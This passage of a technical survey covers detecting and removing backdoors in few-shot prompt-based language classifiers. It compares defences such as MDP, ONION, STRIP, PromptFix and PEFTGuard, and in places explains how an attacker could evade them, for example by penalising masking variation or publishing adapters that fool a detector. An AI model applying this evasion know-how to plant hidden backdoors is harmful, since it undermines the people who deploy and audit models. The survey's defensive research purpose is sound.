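The results here favor STRIP because they use the best replacement rate for each attack, which a deployer could not choose. ONION has a particular problem with abusive posts because it often treats the offensive words themselves as odd and deletes them. The classifier then correctly labels the remaining text inoffensive.

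### What goes wrong with 16 examples per class

RAP probably suffers most from a shortage of data. For RoBERTa-large, it has to train a vector of 1,024 numbers on the 16 examples of the protected class. Training can easily find a vector that lowers the probability by the right amount on those 16 but behaves differently on new text. RAP then has to set its threshold using the same 16 examples.

STRIP draws its replacement words from the user's texts and ranks them by how often they occur in one text compared with the others. With only 32 short reviews, both the words and their ranking depend heavily on chance. ONION measures fluency with GPT-2, so it needs the user's examples only to set the threshold. Qi and colleagues found that changing this threshold hardly affected clean accuracy, so a poor choice does less harm.

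RAP may have problems beyond a shortage of data. Mei and colleagues tested it against NOTABLE, their backdoor that ties a trigger to likely label words, on classifiers trained with thousands of examples. Even with the threshold that worked best against the attack, the backdoor succeeded 98.8% of the time on SST-2, 90.8% on IMDB and 89.5% on Twitter. They suggest that a prompted model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so an added word shifts the prediction less than it would with a classification head. If they are right, more clean examples would not fully restore RAP's performance on prompted classifiers.

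### How MDP works

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*, by Xi and colleagues, introduced masking-differential prompting (MDP) for this setting. It uses the few labelled examples as reference points, and works as follows:

1. For each of the user's 32 examples, MDP stores the model's probabilities for every vocabulary word in the blank.
2. It computes the same probabilities for the new input and measures their distance from each stored set, which gives a list of 32 distances.
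3. It masks about 20% of the input's tokens at random, computes the 32 distances again, and compares the two rankings of the reference points from nearest to farthest.
4. It repeats the masking 50 times and flags the input if the agreement between the rankings varies by more than a threshold.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the new input's probabilities k and an example's probabilities a, it is

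D(k ‖ a) = Σ k(v) log( k(v) / a(v) ), summed over every word v in the vocabulary

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. MDP compares the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If three reference points change from the order A, B, C to B, A, C, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so the coefficient is 1/3.

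The reference points make a large difference. When Xi and colleagues instead measured how much the classifier's confidence in its answer varied under masking, the false acceptance rate for a rare-word trigger on SST-2 rose from 1.8% to 24.9%. With this measure, the rate for the other four attacks on that dataset was between 47.8% and 73.3%.

STRIP flags inputs whose predictions stay fixed, while MDP flags inputs whose predictions vary. Both can work because a triggered prediction is stable until the mask covers the trigger. STRIP works when most copies keep the trigger, and MDP needs some copies to lose it. If the trigger is one token, about 40 of the 50 masked copies still contain it and give nearly the same answer. In the other ten, the trigger is gone and the prediction changes to the class that the remaining text supports.

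A clean prediction usually depends on several words, so masking shifts it more gradually. But SST-2 reviews average fewer than 16 words, and the sentiment of some depends on a single adjective. MDP therefore has an optional training step that adjusts the template so that clean examples give similar predictions with and without masking. Giving this step too little weight has no effect, while giving it too much makes the classifier less accurate and lets more triggers through.

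### The evasion theorem

Xi and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, an attacker has to choose between a strong backdoor and an inconspicuous one. The vocabulary has two words, + and −, and the attacker wants the model to predict +. The input has n tokens, one of which is the trigger, and the detector masks one token at a time. The model gives + a probability of p* on the single reference example.

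Let κ⁻ be the probability of + when the mask covers the trigger, and κ⁺ the probability when it covers any other token. The KL divergence from the reference example is

h(p) = p log(p / p*) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − p*))

One of the n possible masks gives h(κ⁻) and the other n − 1 give h(κ⁺). The standard deviation of these n values is (√(n − 1) / n) × |h(κ⁺) − h(κ⁻)|, so to stay below a threshold γ the attacker needs

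|h(κ⁺) − h(κ⁻)| ≤ (n / √(n − 1)) × γ

For 16 tokens with p* = 0.1, κ⁻ = 0.2 and κ⁺ = 0.9, h(0.9) is 1.758 and h(0.2) is 0.044 using natural logarithms, a difference of 1.713. Multiplying this difference by √15 / 16, or 0.242, gives a variation of about 0.41. The attack passes only if the threshold is at least that high.

The attacker could use a weaker backdoor. If the trigger raises the probability only to 0.6, the variation drops to 0.17, and the classifier still outputs +. As the probability approaches 0.5, the variation approaches 0.11, so a threshold below 0.11 would catch every working trigger in this example. A deployer can set the threshold that low only if clean inputs vary even less.

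The theorem covers only a trigger that a single mask can remove. If the trigger occurs twice, masking one token leaves the other copy in place, and the variation could be close to zero. The real method masks 20% of the tokens, so it would cover both copies about 4% of the time, compared with 20% for a single copy. That would roughly halve the variation. Xi and colleagues tested inputs with one trigger each.

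MDP might also miss a writing style used as a trigger, because a style doesn't depend on any one token. It might miss a trigger in the template too, as in ProAttack, because it masks only the input.

### Tests on five datasets

Xi and colleagues tested MDP on RoBERTa-large with DART's continuous prompts and 16 examples per class. They planted backdoors with five attacks. BadNets, EP and LWP use rare words as triggers, AddSent uses a neutral sentence, and SOS requires several words to occur together. They chose each detector's threshold to target a 5% false rejection rate. Against BadNets on SST-2, the false acceptance rate was 1.77% for MDP, 9.28% for ONION, 64.28% for RAP and 87.44% for STRIP.

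The table gives false acceptance rates, in percent, averaged over the five attacks. The last column comes from a separate test with templates made of ordinary words.

| Dataset | STRIP | RAP | ONION | MDP, continuous prompts | MDP, word templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 81.8 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 13.1 (without SOS) |
| Film reviews (MR) | 76.0 | 49.4 | 29.4 | 5.3 | 24.4 |
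| Product reviews (CR) | 85.1 | 46.4 | 19.4 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 85.5 | 38.6 | 24.7 | 8.4 | 22.5 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 77.0 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 4.9 | 27.4 |

With continuous prompts, MDP is clearly the best on average. In Xi and colleagues' results, ONION has a lower false acceptance rate in three of the 25 cases (against EP on CR, and against EP and LWP on SUBJ), although they write that MDP has the lowest rate in every case.

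STRIP performed poorly partly because of its settings and partly because data was scarce. Xi and colleagues gave it five copies of each input and replaced a quarter of the words in each copy. At that rate, a single trigger word would be lost from at least one copy about 76% of the time.

MDP's false rejection rates are surprisingly steady. On the four two-class datasets, 18 of the 20 rates are within 0.6 percentage points of the intended 5%. Xi and colleagues averaged over five draws of the data, but thresholds based on 32 examples should still produce rates with a standard deviation of nearly two points. RAP's rates on the same datasets range from 0.1% to 15.2%. Xi and colleagues may therefore have set MDP's thresholds with more clean data than a few-shot user has, perhaps while searching for the best settings. If so, a real user could get many more false alarms or missed triggers than the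 table implies.

This doubt concerns only the threshold. How well MDP separates triggered inputs from clean ones can be measured without a threshold, using AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5. MDP's AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00 in all 25 cases, while the other methods' AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.88.

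However, ONION's AUC figures are not comparable with its error rates. Against BadNets on SST-2, it is reported to catch 90.7% of triggered inputs with 2.8% false rejections, which implies an AUC of at least 0.88, but its AUC is given as 0.64. The AUC may come from using the change in perplexity directly as a suspicion score, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) does, and the error rates from ONION's usual word filtering.

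### Word templates and other gaps

MDP is much weaker with templates made of ordinary words. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because trainable vectors can be adjusted more freely to make predictions on clean inputs insensitive to masking. With word templates, MDP's average false acceptance rates are close to those ONION achieved with continuous prompts, and slightly worse on CR. Xi and colleagues didn't test ONION with word templates, but its filtering step doesn't use the template, so its results might be similar to those with continuous prompts. For a user with a hand-written template, MDP may offer little advantage over a simpler filter.

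Xi and colleagues found that false acceptance fell steadily as they increased the number of reference examples from 4 to 64 per class, and that 16 were often enough for satisfactory results. They did not test MDP with fewer than four examples per class, on other language models, or on tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

They also left two attacks on prompt-based learning to future work: BadPrompt, in which the user deploys the returned model unchanged, and BToP, which ties each trigger to a fixed vector at the blank. MDP might well detect BToP, since masking the trigger should greatly change the predictions for the blank, but this needs testing. MDP also requires the probabilities of all vocabulary words, so it can't be used with a service that returns only labels.

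### Filtering odd words

Xu and colleagues tried a simpler version of ONION against their own two attacks, BToP and AToP (which searches for phrases that mislead a clean model). Their filter deletes every word whose removal lowers the perplexity at all. This is equivalent to setting ONION's threshold to zero, so the user needs no validation examples. The filter lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points on film reviews and 5.0 points on hate speech.

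The filter worked well against AToP. It cut the success rate of AToP's position-sensitive five-token phrases from 62.6% to 14.4% on film reviews and from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech. Both filtered rates were lower than those of random five-word phrases without a filter, which succeeded 33.0% and 29.2% of the time.

BToP still succeeded 79.7% of the time on film reviews and 87.9% on hate speech. Xu and colleagues conclude that the filter has limited effect on backdoors, but these rates again count an attack as successful if any of six triggers works. If each trigger had an independent 23% chance, at least one would succeed on 79% of inputs, so the filter may still stop most attempts by an attacker who has only one try.

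Results against NOTABLE vary much more between datasets. With the most favourable threshold, ONION reduced the backdoor's success rate to 29.7% on SST-2, but the rate remained at 91.5% on Twitter and 100% on IMDB. Mei and colleagues explain that tweets already contain many nonsense words and that deleting one word from a long review barely changes its perplexity.

Yang and colleagues also found ONION weak on Twitter, which fits the explanation for tweets. But ONION let through only 7.7% of rare-word triggers in their test on IMDB, which does not fit the explanation for long reviews. The results may differ because the two groups implemented the filter or chose the thresholds differently.

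For large language models, *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that ONION's effect depends on both the attack and the model. On news topics, the CBA attack's success rate after filtering was between 25.8% and 49.6%, depending on the model, while the Sleeper attack's was still 100%. ONION removes only individual words that look out of place, so it finds little to remove when the trigger is an emotional tone or an ordinary sentence.

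### A detector for models that write by filling blanks

A more recent detector combines ideas close to those of ONION and MDP. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that begin with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill it in over several steps. Their method, UNMASK, masks each token of the prompt in turn and computes

suspicion = influence × m / (m + c)

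Influence is how much the predicted answer changes when the token is masked, again measured by KL divergence. The probability the model assigns to the token is c when the rest of the prompt is visible and m when the whole prompt is masked. Whether the prompt is flagged depends on the highest score in it.

The second factor reduces the influence of clean words that might mislead MDP. If a verb strongly affects the answer but also fits its sentence, with c = 0.2 and m = 0.001, the factor is 0.005, so the verb's influence hardly counts. For an inserted word with c = 0.0001 and the same m, the factor is 0.91.

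Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK in 40 settings with four models and two attacks, one of them ShadowMask from *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). At a 5% false rejection rate, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered inputs, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven methods adapted from other models. It also identified the correct token more than 99% of the time.

BERT and RoBERTa can also predict a masked word from the words on both sides, so a deployer could compute a similar score for a few-shot classifier. UNMASK still sets its threshold using clean inputs, so with 32 examples the false rejection rate would be as uncertain as before.

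### Attackers who know the detector

None of the five attacks used to test MDP was designed to evade it, and nobody seems to have published an attack that is. Its good results may therefore not hold against an attacker who knows how it works. The 2025 survey *LLM Security* still lists MDP as a defence for few-shot learners.

Such attackers have already been considered for other detectors. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack on image classifiers that adds two penalties to the training loss, so that triggered images have the same spread of entropies as clean ones and STRIP can't separate them. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker might defeat RAP by making clean predictions as resistant to disturbance as triggered ones. An attacker who trains the model could try to evade MDP by penalising variation under masking.

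It is an open question for MDP whether that would leave a working backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried a comparable attack on UNMASK, penalising the change in predictions that the detector measures. In the configuration they tested, the penalty greatly reduced the attack's success rate. This is the same trade-off as in MDP's theorem, though in a different kind of model. UNMASK also detected the ordinary-word and multi-token triggers they tried, where a detector that looks for one odd token seems most likely to fail.

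## Removing a backdoor with few clean examples

A detector such as MDP rejects suspicious inputs but leaves the backdoor in the model. Removing the backdoor changes the classifier so that the trigger no longer affects its answers. A repaired spam filter can therefore deliver a legitimate message that happens to contain the trigger. But the repair affects every input, so a bad one makes the classifier worse even on inputs without the trigger.

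### Reconstructing the trigger, then retraining

Removal methods for text classifiers have typically worked in two stages. They search for a phrase that behaves like the trigger, then retrain the model to give correct labels when that phrase is present. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, developed a leading example, known as DBS. For each possible target label y′, DBS looks for the phrase t that minimises

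average of L(f(x with t inserted), y′) over the clean examples x

If one short phrase pushes almost every text towards the same label, it is probably the trigger or something similar.

DBS can't try every phrase, so it represents each trigger token as a weighted average of all the vocabulary's vectors and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The weight of entry j is

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ / λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ / λ)

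where w is a trainable score and λ is called the temperature. If there were only two entries, with scores of 1 and 0, their weights would be 62% and 38% at a temperature of 2, but the first would have almost all the weight at 0.1. A high temperature makes the search easy but tends to produce a blend that matches no real word. A low one forces a choice of word, but the search easily gets stuck on a wrong one. DBS therefore starts high and halves the temperature whenever the loss is small enough. When it isn't, DBS raises the temperature again and adds random noise to the scores.

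With 20 examples per class, DBS distinguished clean sentiment classifiers from tampered ones with 95.4% accuracy. It also used a known clean model as a reference to avoid mistaking ordinary words of praise for a trigger. To remove the backdoors, Shen and colleagues retrained 20 tampered sentiment classifiers on 10% of the original training data, with the reconstructed trigger added to a fifth of those texts. The attack's success rate fell from 98.0% to 5.1%, while accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.2%.

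Both stages are less reliable with only two or four examples. Many phrases other than the trigger will change the label of two reviews. If the first stage picks one of them, retraining teaches the model to resist the wrong phrase. Retraining also adjusts millions of weights to fit a few texts, which can damage what the model has already learned.

### How PromptFix works

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, designed a removal method for this setting. It leaves all the model's weights unchanged and trains two small sets of vectors, usually ten in each. The trigger vectors t imitate the worst trigger the method can find. The fixing vectors p go in front of every input and learn to cancel the effect of t. The objective is

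minimise over p: w · L(f(p, x), y) − min over t of L(f(p, t, x), y′)

where y is the correct label, y′ is the suspected target label and w balances the two terms. The first term keeps p from spoiling the classification of clean text. The inner minimum is small when some t can still force the target label despite p. Because of the minus sign, p has to make even the best t fail.

Two examples say little about accuracy on other texts, so PromptFix adds the penalty

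‖φ(x) − φ(p, x)‖²

where φ(x) is the vector that the suspect model computes for the text before choosing a label. The penalty keeps this vector nearly the same with and without p. The suspect model can serve as its own reference because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean text, so the user doesn't need a trusted model.

Training alternates between the two sets of vectors:

1. For 100 steps, PromptFix holds p fixed and trains t to produce the target label.
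2. For another 100 steps, it holds t fixed and trains p to restore the correct label, with the penalty included.
3. It repeats both steps for 25 rounds. The user then discards t and keeps p in front of every input.

The published pseudocode resets both sets at the start of each round. That would discard the previous round's repair, so it is probably an error.

The trigger vectors remain blends of words rather than real words because they only need to activate the backdoor. Each new round can find parts of the backdoor that the last repair missed. In DistilBERT, ten fixing vectors contain 7,680 trainable numbers, far fewer than the model's weights, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

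PromptFix also has to guess the target label. It runs the procedure for each candidate and records how often the trigger vectors succeed on the training examples as the repair proceeds. It then picks the candidate with the highest score, which is the mean of these success rates minus their standard deviation. The method assumes that a real backdoor gives high, steady success rates, while the trigger vectors found for a wrong label are weak and erratic. With two examples these rates are very coarse, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the guess is right.

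### Tests on tampered models

The main test used 100 tampered DistilBERT models from the TrojAI programme that classify Amazon reviews. The table gives accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in percent. The example counts are probably per class. The last row shows results for a version that stops adjusting p once the loss is low enough and also uses unlabelled text for the penalty.

| Method | 2 examples | 4 examples |
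|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88.4 / 91.06 | 88.4 / 91.06 |
| DBS | 64.08 / 12.33 | 71.22 / 10.60 |
| PromptFix | 75.92 / 15.93 | 75.19 / 10.56 |
| PromptFix with threshold and unlabelled text | 73.38 / 12.88 | 75.20 / 10.00 |

With two examples, PromptFix keeps about 12 points more accuracy than DBS, but slightly more attacks succeed against it. The 15.93% average may be a misprint for 16.93%, because the paper gives 18.07% for triggers made of characters and 16.36% for words and phrases, and an average can't be lower than both. DBS was run here without its clean reference model, which is a fair comparison for few-shot users but doesn't test DBS as designed.

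A low attack success rate can also be misleading. A classifier that never gives the target label stops every attack, but it is only 50% accurate on two balanced classes. Accuracy after the DBS repairs is 64.08%, not far above that, so the repairs may have worked partly by making the classifier less likely to give the target label for any input. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened, but Zhang and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

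They also tried five other attacks on BERT classifiers of film reviews (SST-2), again with accuracy followed by success rate:

| Attack | No repair | DBS | PromptFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWP (rare words) | 91.32 / 99.78 | 78.20 / 45.18 | 90.17 / 21.60 |
| EP (rare words) | 90.61 / 100 | 73.04 / 12.61 | 90.44 / 12.94 |
| NeuBA (not tied to one task) | 92.04 / 60.77 | 81.88 / 27.08 | 91.43 / 10.31 |
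| TrojanLM (natural-sounding sentences) | 90.99 / 87.72 | 87.67 / 53.07 | 85.61 / 34.87 |
| SynBkd (a sentence structure) | 90.50 / 90.79 | 81.27 / 62.50 | 89.13 / 55.92 |

PromptFix loses much less accuracy here than on the TrojAI models, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how many examples these repairs used. More than half of the attacks with the syntactic trigger still succeed, probably because this trigger is a sentence structure spread over the whole text, and ten vectors in front of the text imitate it badly. Elsewhere the paper gives a success rate of 62.52% for the same case, which would mean PromptFix did no better than DBS.

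SOS, the attack with a multi-word trigger, is even harder to remove and still succeeds 72.13% of the time after the repair. The attacker trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers, so a search that gradually improves its imitation of the trigger has no early sign of progress. Masking ten tokens in each of five copies of the input, classifying the copies and taking a vote lowered the success rate to 31.16%.

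Long triggers cause a related problem. In ten TrojAI models with triggers of at least six tokens, the attack success rate after a two-example repair was 76.0% when the repair used one trigger vector and 20.2% when it used ten. A user doesn't know the real trigger's length and has to guess high.

All the TrojAI models use a classification head, so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers that fill in a blank. The difference matters because BToP's triggers have no target label until the user trains the classifier, so DBS has nothing to search for beforehand. Zhang and colleagues propose training the fixing vectors together with the task's own continuous prompt, but they give only a formula and no results.

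### Whether to accept the lost accuracy

With two examples, the PromptFix repair causes about 12.5 extra mistakes per 100 clean reviews and prevents about 75 per 100 reviews that contain the trigger. If all mistakes are equally bad, the repair is worthwhile only when more than 14% of inputs contain the trigger, which is very unlikely. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the threshold falls to about one input in 600. That rate is plausible for a spam filter under attack, but not for a company that sorts its own survey answers.

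These figures are for models that have a backdoor. A cautious user might also repair a clean model and lose accuracy without any benefit, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how PromptFix affects clean models.

On ten models, using 20 clean examples per class instead of two cut the attack's success rate from 17.5% to 6.8%, but accuracy stayed at about 82%.

Replacing the model is often better than repairing it. Even before any fine-tuning, the untampered RoBERTa-large of Gao and colleagues classified film reviews more accurately than the repaired TrojAI models classified Amazon reviews. The datasets differ, but a user who can download a trusted pre-trained model has little reason to repair a suspect one. Repair makes more sense when the suspect model has something the user can't easily reproduce, such as training on a large private dataset.

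### Repairs that need more data or a trusted model

Luong and Chen found that training with LoRA often leaves an existing backdoor in place. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) designed a defence for this situation, called PSIM, in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*.

PSIM filters out poisoned inputs but doesn't repair the model. It trains a second copy of the suspect model on the user's clean texts with random labels. The copy then has low confidence on ordinary reviews but high confidence on texts containing the trigger, so PSIM rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds about 0.7. For a rare-word trigger in a RoBERTa model trained with LoRA, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. Against a syntactic trigger in BERT with P-tuning, 39.7% of attacks still succeeded. PSIM needs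 no trusted model, but the experiments used the benchmarks' clean training sets, which contain thousands of texts for film reviews. With only 32 texts, the copy might memorise the random labels and keep high confidence on every input.

W2SDefense, from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, does change the model. The user fine-tunes a small trusted model, such as BERT, on clean data. The large suspect model then trains on the same data with LoRA, minimising

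a × (loss on the correct labels) + b × (divergence from the small model's outputs) + c × (squared distance from its internal vectors)

On film reviews, this cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger in Llama 3 from 99.8% to 2.2%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 95.8%. It also did not harm models without a backdoor. It worked less well on news topics, where a syntactic trigger in Vicuna still succeeded 46.8% of the time.

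The news experiment used 8,000 clean training examples. A user with that much data and a trusted BERT could deploy the BERT instead. In the PSIM experiments, an untampered BERT was 93.0% accurate on film reviews, so repairing an 8-billion-parameter model gains about three points. The method makes more sense for tasks that BERT can't do, such as writing summaries. Trained on 32 examples, the small model would be a poor teacher.

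One of the defences that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison suits a user with little data. This defence, from Mo and colleagues, places clean demonstrations in the prompt. It reduced the success rate of the same rare-word attack to between 3.9% and 16.5% on three large models. BERT-family classifiers gain too little from demonstrations to use it.

Other recent methods for large models differ mainly in what they ask of the user:

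- *Lethe* (2025) merges the suspect model with a clean one, which the user makes by training a trusted base model on a small amount of clean data.
- Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, need no clean model. They detect poisoned examples and train the model to move away from its old answers on them, so the user must have some of the poisoned data and not just the weights.
- *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights to remove a single direction that represents the backdoor. This takes no training, but it suits users who already know something about the trigger.
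- *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) also removes directions from the weights and finds them with a small set of clean samples. Its tests cover models that process images as well as text.
- *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, which should weaken the unknown one because backdoors for the same task cause similar changes inside the model. The user needs inputs paired with correct answers.

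The last idea fits Huang and colleagues' finding that installing a second backdoor often erases the first. None of the five ideas has an established result for a BERT-family classifier with 32 examples. Lost accuracy is also a problem outside few-shot learning. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CROW, another removal method, substantially lowered large models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

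### Screening adapters and whole models

A user with several downloads to choose from may prefer to screen them and reject the suspicious ones. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to recognise backdoored adapters from their weights alone. The classifier needs no clean text and doesn't run the model. In most tests it was 98% to 100% accurate, including on adapters for RoBERTa-base.

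PEFTGuard requires a collection of adapters already labelled clean or backdoored, rather than clean text, and a new collection for each base model with differently sized weights. It was 97% accurate with 100 training adapters and 100% accurate with 200. Few users could build such a collection, but a website that hosts adapters could build it once for everyone.

The detector also has to be trained on similar attacks. When trained only on adapters with rare-word triggers, it was 50% accurate on three other kinds of attack, no better than guessing. Training on three kinds and combining several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A detector trained on LoRA failed on AdaLoRA, a variant in which the size of the update differs between layers, ranking every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

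Sun and colleagues' results are less reassuring than their conclusion that an attacker can evade PEFTGuard only by considerably degrading the adapter. In the attack they tested, the attacker trains a copy of the detector and adjusts the adapter's weights to fool it. One version evaded detection every time and lowered clean accuracy only from 97.1% to 96.9%. The backdoors' average success rate fell to 45.5%, but the standard deviation was 48.1 points, which is possible only if most adapters had rates close to either 0% or 100%. An attacker could therefore make several adapters and publish one whose backdoor still works.

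The best removal method tested, fine-mixing, combines the suspect weights with those of the original pre-trained model and then trains on clean sentences, in this case 2,500 per class. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% of an untampered model, and accuracy fell by less than a point. It requires a trusted base model and far more text than a few-shot user has.

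A simpler detector looks for a sign that backdoors tend to leave, which is that an adapter's update is concentrated in a few directions. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four weight matrices in one layer: the overall size of the update, its largest singular value, that value's share of the total, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how many extreme entries the matrix has. The detector made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each of three models, but a detector that misses 5% of backdoors would still catch all 50 about 8% of the time. The method also needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for calibration, the test used the same kinds of trigger as the calibration, and the attackers did not try to evade detection. *Token-Level Generalization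 in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters, in one group of adapters for a small model.

A general-purpose language model can screen weights without such a collection, but results so far are mixed. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), the model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and none of 80 clean ones. However, it flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When it read a comparison of outputs instead, it flagged 41 of those 48 and one of 48 clean adapters.

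Researchers have also applied trigger reconstruction to whole language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for phrases that recur in them. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, or triggers in models trained to ignore near matches, as in SOS.

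The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close in meaning to the trigger of a tampered Llama 2 model, although none of them activated the backdoor. Such phrases are enough reason to reject a downloaded model during screening, but DBS-style retraining would need one that activates the backdoor.

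## Robustness, stability and calibration after few-shot training

A clean classifier can fail on altered text, change its answers when a user rewords the template, or assign 0.9 confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time. These weaknesses can occur without an attacker, although an attacker can exploit them. They are hard to measure because a user with 32 labelled examples needs most of them for training.

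### Accuracy on altered text

Nookala and colleagues tested classifiers on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and on AdvGLUE, which contains deliberately altered inputs for the same tasks. The altered inputs came from 14 attack methods, some automatic and some relying on human writers. People then checked the results, because up to 90% of the inputs produced by some automatic methods were invalid.

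All the classifiers used ALBERT-xxlarge, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters. The few-shot ones had 64 labelled examples per class. PET here means four models with different templates and label words, whose answers are combined. iPET goes further by having the models label 500 extra texts for one another over three rounds of training. The table gives averages over the six tasks, in percent:

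| Training | Accuracy, ordinary inputs | Accuracy, altered inputs | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all data | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 64 per class | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1 |
| LM-BFF (one template) | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| PET (several templates) | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 |
| iPET (unlabelled text) | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 |

Nookala and colleagues conclude that plain prompt-based learning is less robust than full fine-tuning, and that using unlabelled text or several templates reverses this. The evidence for the first claim is weak. The relative drop for LM-BFF, the plain prompt-based method, is only 1.6 points larger than for full fine-tuning. Measured by accuracy, it is larger on three of the six tasks (four, according to the paper's text). On altered question pairs, LM-BFF's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs.

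The second claim has better support. iPET and LM-BFF are almost equally accurate on ordinary inputs, but iPET is about seven points more accurate on altered ones. Some of this gap may come from extra labels, since iPET used two sets of 64 examples per class, but labels alone don't seem to explain it. With 128 examples per class, LM-BFF reached 58.8% accuracy on altered film reviews, and iPET reached 65.9%.

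With 64 training examples per class, LM-BFF was 15 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered inputs but only 0.4 points more accurate on deliberately altered ones.

### What the relative drop hides

The relative drop is the loss of accuracy divided by the original accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 54% has a larger relative drop (40%) than one that falls from 60% to 45% (25%), but it is nine points more accurate under attack.

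The table shows the same pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning on 64 examples per class has both the smallest relative drop and the lowest accuracy on altered inputs. On RTE, the small entailment dataset, its accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 53.3%, because it was hardly better than guessing on the original inputs. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have a relative drop of zero on balanced data.

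Nookala and colleagues chose this measure to find out whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under attack. Knowing this is useful to an owner who can measure only ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on the altered inputs is a better basis for choosing between classifiers, and the fully trained model still scores highest of the five on it. iPET comes within 1.2 points of that model with far fewer labels.

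The relative drop in accuracy also obscures the effect of adding examples. Nookala and colleagues report that more examples slightly reduce the drop, but their figures for LM-BFF don't show a steady trend. On film reviews, the drop was 39.0% with 16 examples per class, 42.4% with 64 and 33.4% with 256. On MNLI, a large entailment dataset, it rose from 28.9% with 16 examples to 35.6% with 256. Accuracy on altered inputs improved on both tasks, from 56.5% to 63.1% on film reviews and from 49.1% to 53.6% on MNLI.

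The choice of pre-trained model made a larger difference. With LM-BFF and 64 examples per class, RoBERTa-large was 58.8% accurate on altered film reviews and BERT-large only 29.9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the alterations pushed BERT towards the wrong label. AdvGLUE's inputs are fixed rather than tailored to these classifiers, so an attacker who could test edits on the finished classifier would probably reduce accuracy further.

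### Text from somewhere else

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a more limited finding than the one Nookala and colleagues cite it for, which is that prompt-based few-shot models are more robust than fully fine-tuned ones to natural shifts, where nobody has tampered with the text.

Liu and colleagues compared models that were equally accurate on the kind of text they had been trained on. Few models have exactly the same accuracy, so they trained BERT-base on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results. At equal accuracy, prompt-based fine-tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning on text from other sources, but only on average and only with little data. The advantage disappeared by about 130 training examples for sentiment and about 1,000 for entailment. Models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, another entailment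 dataset, showed no advantage. The prompted model was no more robust without fine-tuning than after training on a few examples, even though without fine-tuning it can't have picked up any quirks of the training set.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. They use different inputs and measure robustness differently, since one holds ordinary accuracy equal and the other divides by it. Repeating the comparison on AdvGLUE at equal ordinary accuracy would show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

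### Order and chance

A few-shot classifier's accuracy can also vary widely without any tampering or change in the kind of text. In-context learning shows this most clearly, because the model's weights stay fixed and only the prompt varies. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) prompted a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with different sets of four labelled film reviews, trying each set in every order. Accuracy ranged from near chance to near the best published results, depending on the reviews and their order. In one comparison, reordering alone moved it from 54.3% to 93.4%. With two reviews in the prompt, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when it came last.

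Zhao and colleagues traced the variation to three habits of the model:

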